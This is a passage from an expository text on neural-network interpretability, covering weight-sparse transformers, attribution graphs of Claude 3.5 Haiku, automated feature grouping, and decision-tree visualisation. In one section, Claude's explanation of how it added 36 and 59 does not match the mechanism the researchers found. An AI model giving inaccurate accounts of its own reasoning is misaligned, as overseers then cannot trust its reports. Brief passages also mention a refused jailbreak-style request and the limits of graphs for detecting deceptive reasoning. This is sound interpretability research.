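Labels also don't help much if a unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers explain such units by superposition, the idea that a network spreads each learned feature over many units, which lets it store more features than it has units. A weight between two units then serves several purposes.

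Even with cleaner units, a large weight may have no useful function. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. The researchers rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. In the direct route from the token "IN" to the output, the largest weight favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It probably exists because the model has to pass all its connections through a channel of 256 numbers, which creates some unintended ones.

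To separate such interference from useful connections, the researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's output and whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse. For "IN", the size of a weight was only weakly related to how much it helped. The weights of a learned feature that responds to Chinese text were easier to interpret, since the largest ones did favour Chinese characters. A picture of the largest weights is therefore not enough to tell whether they show the real mechanism or mostly interference.

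Removing the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect increased the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the usual measure of error), but still left about 99 million of the 331 million connections.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network so that most of its weights are exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformer language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

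A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* also gives the absence of interference weights as the method's main advantage.

The models are still too large to draw whole, so Gao and colleagues extracted a circuit, the part of a network that performs one task, for each of 20 simple tasks. Each node in a circuit is very small, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each line between two nodes is one non-zero weight. They used a computer search to look for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task well enough when the activation of every other node was replaced with that node's average over the training text. At the same level of task performance, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary (dense)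 model with similar overall prediction error.

They drew one circuit in full, with all of its 12 nodes and nine lines. It chooses between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a string:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
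3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the last token.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of that type.

This is close to what a programmer might write. As a check, Gao and colleagues also deleted only the nodes of each circuit from the full model, and the model's performance on the task dropped sharply.

A second circuit decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the list gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the full model to close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the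 circuit than a diagram of it. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The drawings show only the connections that matter for one task, and the same parts have others:

| Task | Parts in the circuit | All connections of these parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation mark | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Closing brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
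| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The description of the bracket circuit also leaves out parts with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think someone could find the quotation circuit by following its connections without knowing the task in advance, but they doubt this would work for the other two. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked these three because the circuits looked simple.

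### What sparse networks cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that modern chips multiply large blocks of numbers very quickly, but are not much faster when many of those numbers are zeros scattered at random.

At any fixed model size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. However, they had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading language model this way. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

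Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and passed the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Two tests on a four-layer model are a start, but they don't show that both models work in the same way throughout.

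### Doubts about the small circuits

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with simple stories instead of code. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. Drori then showed that searching for a small circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use.

In the clearest example, the search looked for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. There was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have created a mechanism for it by choosing which parts to remove.

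Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matched the first. In the sentences used for the search, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well enough. Many of them failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right in 81 per cent of such cases, so it must have worked differently from those circuits.

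Drori's circuits differ slightly from OpenAI's because Drori replaced removed activations with zero instead of their average. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes. Drori attributes this to the search rather than to sparse training, which seems fair. The bracket circuit also predicted a mistake of the full model, which is evidence for the circuit that doesn't depend on the search. Without a test of that kind, a small, readable circuit may be an artefact of the extraction method.

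Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'", and the researchers scored the rule:

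recovery = 1 − (error with the weight active only where the rule applies − normal error) / (error without the weight − normal error)

Suppose the normal error is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If the error is 2.001 when the weight is active only where the rule applies, recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. Recovery should be near 0 when the weight is active only where the rule doesn't apply, or the rule has missed something. A rule passed if recovery was at least 75 per cent where it applied and at most 25 per cent elsewhere, and if it applied to no more than half of the text.

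The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights with a rule that passed on text not used to write the rule. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten more samples was reliably high enough.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
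| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches neither column. The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but sparse models stayed ahead of dense ones in every variation, so the ranking is more informative than any single figure.

About 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some may have a purpose that the rules couldn't express, because the rules were mostly based on one token or its neighbours and couldn't include conditions such as whether a phrase referred to a person. A successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does there. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The rules sorted these into weights for one-digit numbers, two-digit numbers and so on, a distinction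 that would be lost if the neuron were simply labelled "detects digits".

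## Attribution graphs of a language model's computation

An attribution graph shows part of a dense model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are active learned features, and its edges are the contributions these features make to one another and to the output. Unlike training a network to have few connections, this method can be applied to a dense model that already exists.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article with the car detector, presented circuits as learned features joined by weights. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to language models in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the model's neurons because a language model's neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They also drew a separate graph for each prompt, since attention heads connect tokens differently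 on every prompt.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

Each layer of a transformer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Like the attention heads, the MLP adds its results to the token's vector, which later layers take as input.

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It learns to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but it has many more units, and only a few are active at a time. Each unit, called a learned feature, then tends to respond to something recognizable, such as the word "digital". A sparse autoencoder also has sparsely active units, but it only reconstructs a set of activations, while a transcoder imitates what the MLP does to its input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains.

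Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) × a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the activations of the features that read from that layer, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitated MLP output. W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between the imitated and true outputs, plus a penalty for active features. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes the imitation less accurate.

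| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalized) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The researchers then replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder and ran the resulting "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, the replacement model differs from the original too often to explain it without some correction.

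Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. In one comparison, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version showed a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out any step-by-step strengthening that occurs in the original model.

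### Building the graph for one prompt

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues first correct the replacement model. For each token and layer, they add a constant equal to the difference between the original model's MLP output and the replacement model's imitation of it. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers also freeze two sets of values from the original model's run on the prompt: the attention weights and the denominators used in normalization, a step that rescales each token's vector.

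With all of this fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and each edge is a product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines every direct route from s to t, through skip connections and frozen attention heads but not through other features. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the most likely next tokens.

The OR network is simple enough to draw this way without a transcoder. For the input (1, 1):

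| Edges | Activation × weight | Total at the target |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 into h1 | 1 × 1 and 1 × 1 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 into h2 | 1 × 1 and 1 × 1 | 1, after the bias of −1 |
| h1 and h2 into the output | 2 × 1 and 1 × −1 | 1 |

The corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original language model on the chosen prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the graph is right.

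### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Ameisen and colleagues checked what each feature does by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They drew each feature as a heatmap, with the first number on one axis, the second on the other, and colour showing the feature's activation at the "=" sign. The heatmap describes the feature completely for these 10,000 sums. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

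The graph has two main kinds of route, which the model follows in parallel:

- **Approximate size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for that combination, which leads to "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a "6 + 9" feature, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".

Together they favour 95.

The model has a "6 + 9" feature because no feature can detect a sum in a single step. A feature's input is an amount p(a) that depends on the first number, a, plus an amount q(b) that depends on the second number, b. Suppose a feature is active when its input is above zero, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive. Their total equals [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)], so at least one of these brackets must be positive. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither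 of which adds up to 5. So the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations, much like entries in an addition table.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before and didn't match that description.

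The same "6 + 9" feature was active in academic citations. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicted the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This strongly supports the label, because the effect was the one the label implies, even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

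Labels are less certain where no such heatmap is possible. Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it, but Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they tried this with the addition features. For example, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where many features differ only slightly.

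### Pruning and grouping the nodes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output along every route. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix A, whose entry in row t and column s is the share of t's input that comes from s. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence over two steps, A³ gives it over three, and so on:

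B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The formula works like the one for adding up a geometric series.

In a small example, the output gets 0.6 of its input from a feature F and 0.4 from an error node. F gets 0.5 of its input from a token and 0.5 from another error node.

| Route | Influence on the output |
|---|---|
| Token → F → output | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Error → F → output | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
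| Error → output | 0.4 |

The graph's replacement score is 0.3, the fraction of the influence that traces back to the token. A reader who looks only at the last step might wrongly think that the graph explains 60 per cent of the output.

A second score, completeness, gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The output has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 1, and F has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6, so completeness is (0.6 + 0.3) / 1.6, or about 0.56.

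Pruning keeps the most influential nodes and counts the rest as errors. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt about an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph with 236 nodes is already pruned. The default setting typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

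Influence has no sign because the calculation uses absolute values. This is enough for choosing which nodes to keep, but a reader needs the original edges to see whether a node raises or lowers the output.

Finally, researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes, which become the boxes of a simplified diagram. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers put them in one box because only the word's first letter, D, matters here.

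The simplified diagrams also leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that only indicate the prompt is about maths. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, so a score of 0.70 for the pruned graph doesn't apply to the simplified diagram drawn from it.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A substitute can match a model's outputs and still work differently. For example, this network also computes OR:

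k1 = ReLU(x1)

k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

output = k1 + k2

The substitute network matches the original OR network on all four rows of the truth table. At (1, 1), however, k2 is 0, so the graph shows only x1 → k1 → output. x2 seems to play no part, even though the original network treats both inputs alike. The two networks differ at (0.5, 0.5), where the original outputs 1 and the substitute outputs 0.5.

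Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude completed the prompt with "Sacramento".

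The tests supported the addition graph less clearly. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, as if Claude had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The tests are stronger evidence that Claude handles size and last digit separately than they are for any exact account of how the digits combine.

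Such experiments are also only a partly independent test of the graph. With attention frozen, a change to one feature nearly always has the predicted direct effect on the next, because the researchers calculated the edge from the same weights. Indirect effects are more informative, such as when a change to "Dallas" reaches "say Austin" through "Texas". The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often have to push them well below zero to see an effect, and typically choose the range of layers where the effect is largest.

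Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, so the graphs rank the strength of these effects fairly well.

The researchers also made the same changes to the original model and the corrected replacement model, then compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. A single link in an attribution graph is therefore more reliable than a long chain of links.

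Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from rough judgement, that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes. When the method works, a trained person usually has the overall picture after one or two hours but needs more time to test it. The researchers warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because if a search for deceptive reasoning finds nothing, there is still a significant chance that the graph missed it.

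### Why attention goes where it does

Freezing attention keeps the edges linear, but the graph then no longer explains the attention weights. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original type of graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy. An attention grid has the same limitation.

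Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025. The query and the key that make up an attention score are both linear functions of a token's vector. If the vectors are sums of learned features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ over i and j of aᵢ × aⱼ × (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

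Feature i belongs to the token that receives information, and feature j to the token that supplies it. The features have activations aᵢ and aⱼ and directions vᵢ and vⱼ in the tokens' vectors, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention.

For "Sally", the relevant heads gave high scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads. Claude then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

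The extension also found an unexpected mechanism when Claude was asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One set of heads connects the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Claude first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

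The new graph was a partial success in another case, a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. The original graph showed only that Claude answered "B" because of the letter B in the list. The new graph showed that the attention heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, 1945. It is still unclear how Claude recognizes 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

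The extension also needs to show which heads carry each edge, which is difficult when an edge spans many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through any one of the heads or skip them all, which gives 13 options per layer. Over five layers, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes, even without counting the tokens along the way. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers.

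Because the edges pass through the original MLPs, they are no longer linear and may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the particular prompt. The method also explains the attention score of one token at a time, although softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of all the others. It has no automatic way to show why a head gave little weight to the other tokens.

### Error nodes and silent features

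Error nodes leave some graphs almost entirely unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled capitals, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. This is a serious weakness for studying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), which often rely on unusual text.

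Attribution graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity is important. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph doesn't show that suppressing them was part of why Claude answered. The researchers discovered the suppression by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

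The OR network has the same problem. For the input (1, 0), h2 is 0, so the graph contains only x1 → h1 → output. This correctly accounts for the output. If x2 were switched on as well, h2 would become active and keep the output at 1, but a reader of the graph would expect it to rise to 2.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

A graph for one prompt can't show how features interact in general. The transcoder's weights contain direct connections that are the same for every prompt, but many of them are interference, as in the tiny one-layer language model. For example, two features that are never active together may have a large weight between them.

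Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by scaling each weight V from feature i to feature j by how often and how strongly both are active:

adjusted weight = V × average of (aᵢ × aⱼ) / average of aⱼ

If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is 0. For a feature that promotes names of games, far more of the strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But the adjustment can also remove a real effect. If i always prevents j from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the connection disappears.

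General patterns are also hard to find because the features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active in all of them, but found none. Features became even narrower as the transcoder got larger. This is one reason people have to group features by hand.

### Grouping features automatically

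Recent projects have automated the grouping for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from texts that activate it, then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

They compared the results with 15 graphs whose features people had grouped. In one test, a language model received a group's description and ten feature descriptions and had to pick the feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded for 66.6 per cent of the human groups and 80.8 per cent of the automatic ones built from the 50 most influential features. In another, it had to pick out texts that activate the group's features, and it did about equally well for both kinds of group (81.8 and 81.7 per cent).

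These tests measure whether a group's members fit its description, not whether they play the same role in the computation. This favours a language model that sorts features by description. The program ignores the edges of the graph and the position of each feature.

The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also applied it to graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model choose ten for people to review. Two were interesting. In one, features about rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model's full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

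Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they behave. They measure each feature's activation on four or five variations of the prompt and apply fixed rules, so anyone can check which rule put a feature in its group. For example, a feature that is always strongest on "Texas" is labeled a detector for that word, and one that peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before "capital" is labeled "say capital".

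On the Dallas prompt, the rules sorted 458 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83. The human version has 21 features in five groups and a completeness of 0.70. The higher score is unsurprising with so many more features, but a diagram with 21 is easier to check.

Birardi and Paulo also tested the groups by trying to change the model's answers. They suppressed the features for one state and its capital and strengthened those for another. When Texas was the new state, the model answered "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states with automatic Texas groups, and for 38 with Texas groups made by people. The groups for the other 49 states were automatic in both cases, so the comparison tests only the Texas groups. Suppressing and strengthening random features instead never worked.

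The results varied more across other topics:

| Question | Answer changed as intended | With random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author who created a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are the best results from several combinations of groups and many strengths, though the random features got a similar search. They show that the groups have specific effects on the answer. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the failures come from their rules, the graphs or the transcoder, but they think the frozen attention may explain some of the failures.

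### Other models and open tools

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a transcoder with 2 million features on a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Shared tools save other researchers from repeating much of the work. The open library circuit-tracer computes the graphs, the website Neuronpedia displays them, and the library *CLT-Forge* (2026) trains cross-layer transcoders and builds graphs from them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used circuit-tracer to study how models handle several languages. It kept the features responsible for 80 per cent of the effect on the output and the edges responsible for 95 per cent.

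These tools make the method easier to run and check, but they don't remove its limits. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the method to models that read both images and text, but still freezes attention and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

*DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for FLUX.1 and SD3.5-medium, models that generate an image over many small steps. As the image develops, influence shifts from features of the text prompt to features of the image. The paper also uses the graphs to choose features for overriding the colour a model tends to give an object. These features overrode the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than features chosen because they were active together, but on SD3.5-medium they still destroyed a third of the objects.

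### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a graph with good labels and no error nodes may be only one of several that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started instead from candidate algorithms and looked for each one inside the network, several passed the usual causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

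The OR network shows how this can happen. If any output of at least 0.5 counts as a 1, the whole network gives the right answer in all four cases, and so does h1 alone, whose outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit would keep only h1 and conclude that h2 does nothing, while one who wants to explain the exact output would keep both. h1 can also be described either as counting the inputs that are on or as detecting whether any input is on, and the thresholded output gives no reason to prefer one description.

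Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a large language model, so it is unclear how common the problem is in these models. Transcoders narrow the choice somewhat, because they must match the output of every MLP and not only the final answer. But for the Copenhagen prompt, two kinds of transcoder trained on the same model gave different graphs, only one of which contained a seven-step path. To choose between them, a researcher would have to find a change to the model for which the two graphs predict different results.

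## How decision trees are drawn and read

The drawing of a small decision tree can contain the whole model, so a reader can work out any prediction by hand. An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about a model, and its readers have to allow for error nodes and frozen values. Readers of a decision tree will find it harder to judge how much to infer about the data from the tree's shape, because a quite different tree often predicts almost as well.

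### How an algorithm grows a tree

Most algorithms build a tree from the root down. At each box, the algorithm tries every variable and threshold, and keeps the test that makes the resulting groups as uniform as possible. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, adds up one term per class:

Gini impurity = Σ over classes c of p(c) × (1 − p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of the group that belongs to class c. The result is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes.

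Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, 40 of whom returned within a month. The algorithm tries the test "age over 65":

| Group | Patients | Returned | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Over 65 | 50 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 65 or under | 50 | 10 | 0.32 |

Each new group contains half the patients, so the average impurity after the split is 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.40, down from 0.48. All the improvement comes from the younger group. The older group is as mixed as the full set, although most of its members did return.

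The algorithm then splits each group in the same way. It stops when it reaches a limit, such as a maximum depth or a minimum number of patients per leaf. Each leaf predicts the most common class among its patients.

This procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best test at each step without looking ahead. It can fail when variables matter only in combination. In the truth table for exclusive or, half of the outputs are 1, so the impurity is 0.5. After a split on x1, each group still has one 0 and one 1, so the impurity stays at 0.5. The same happens with a split on x2. An algorithm that requires every split to reduce impurity would stop at the root, although a tree that tests x1 and then x2 classifies all four rows correctly.

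*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys algorithms that search for the best tree of a limited size instead of growing one greedily. Several studies found that such trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. The search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A recent compromise called SPLIT optimizes the upper levels of the tree and grows the rest greedily.

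Even the best tree can be large. A tree for exclusive or has to test x2 in both branches. With ten variables, a tree for the rule "an odd number of inputs are 1" needs 1,024 leaves. Vidal and Ferry also describe decision diagrams, in which branches can rejoin. A diagram for the same rule needs only 19 tests.

### What each box should show

If the hospital's tree stopped after one split, a bare drawing would show only the test and two leaves, "returns" and "doesn't return". The leaves would look equally certain, although "returns" is wrong for 20 of the 50 patients who reach it and "doesn't return" for 10 of 50. Each box should therefore show the number of cases that reach it and the share in each class, as well as any test. The number is needed alongside the share because a leaf where two out of two patients returned is much weaker evidence than one where 200 out of 200 did.

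The numbers in a tree's leaves usually come from the training data. This makes the leaves look more reliable than they are, because the algorithm chose its tests to separate those same patients. Counts from patients who weren't in the training data would show more accurately how reliable the leaves are.

A threshold can also look more precise than it is. If the training data contain nobody between the ages of 60 and 70, any threshold in that range splits the patients in the same way, and many programs print the midpoint, 65. If many patients are 64 or 66, however, a small difference in age sends similar people down different branches. The Python library dtreeviz, by Terence Parr and Prince Grover, draws a histogram of the tested variable in each box, with colours for the classes and a marker at the threshold, so readers can see how many cases lie close to it.

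BaobabView, a tool that Stef van den Elzen and Jarke van Wijk presented in 2011, shows how cases flow through the tree by drawing each branch as a band whose width represents the number of cases and whose colours represent their classes. In the hospital example, two bands of equal width would leave the root. The colour for "returned" would fill three fifths of the band for older patients and one fifth of the other band.

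### Four ways to draw the branches

Most decision trees are drawn as node-link diagrams, with lines connecting the nodes. Three other displays use the position and size of shapes instead of lines. An icicle plot puts a bar for each node directly below its parent's bar. A sunburst wraps these bars into rings around the root. A treemap divides each node's rectangle into smaller rectangles for its children.

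| Display | Number of cases | Works well for | Weakness for decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-link diagram | Text, or the width of the lines | Reading the tests along a path | Becomes very wide with many leaves |
| Icicle plot | Width of the bar | Showing sizes and depth together | Small leaves are too narrow for labels |
| Sunburst | Angle of the segment | An overview of many branches | Labels point in different directions |
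| Treemap | Area of the rectangle | Finding the largest leaves | Little room for the tests above the leaves |

Woodburn, Yang and Marriott (2019), in *Interactive Visualisation of Hierarchical Quantitative Data*, compared such displays on a hierarchy of categories with 7,548 nodes and 15 levels. They tried icicle plots, treemaps, sunbursts and a half-circle version of the sunburst they called a sundown chart. The full sunburst was the least popular in a pilot study with six people, so they left it out of the main experiment, which had 12 other participants.

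| Task | Icicle plot | Sundown chart | Treemap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a given path to a node | 32.6 s | 35.2 s | 53.0 s |
| Say how two nodes are related | 20.0 s | 20.6 s | 44.2 s |
| Find the closest common ancestor of two nodes | 20.3 s | 25.8 s | 33.0 s |

Participants were significantly slower with treemaps than with icicle plots on all three tasks. On a fourth task, judging which of two nodes was larger, they did about equally well with each display. Because people judge lengths better than angles or areas, Woodburn and colleagues had expected icicle plots to do best on this task too. They suggest that the scale printed on every display may have removed the difference. Almost all participants sometimes turned their heads to read the sundown chart, and some felt slight motion sickness.

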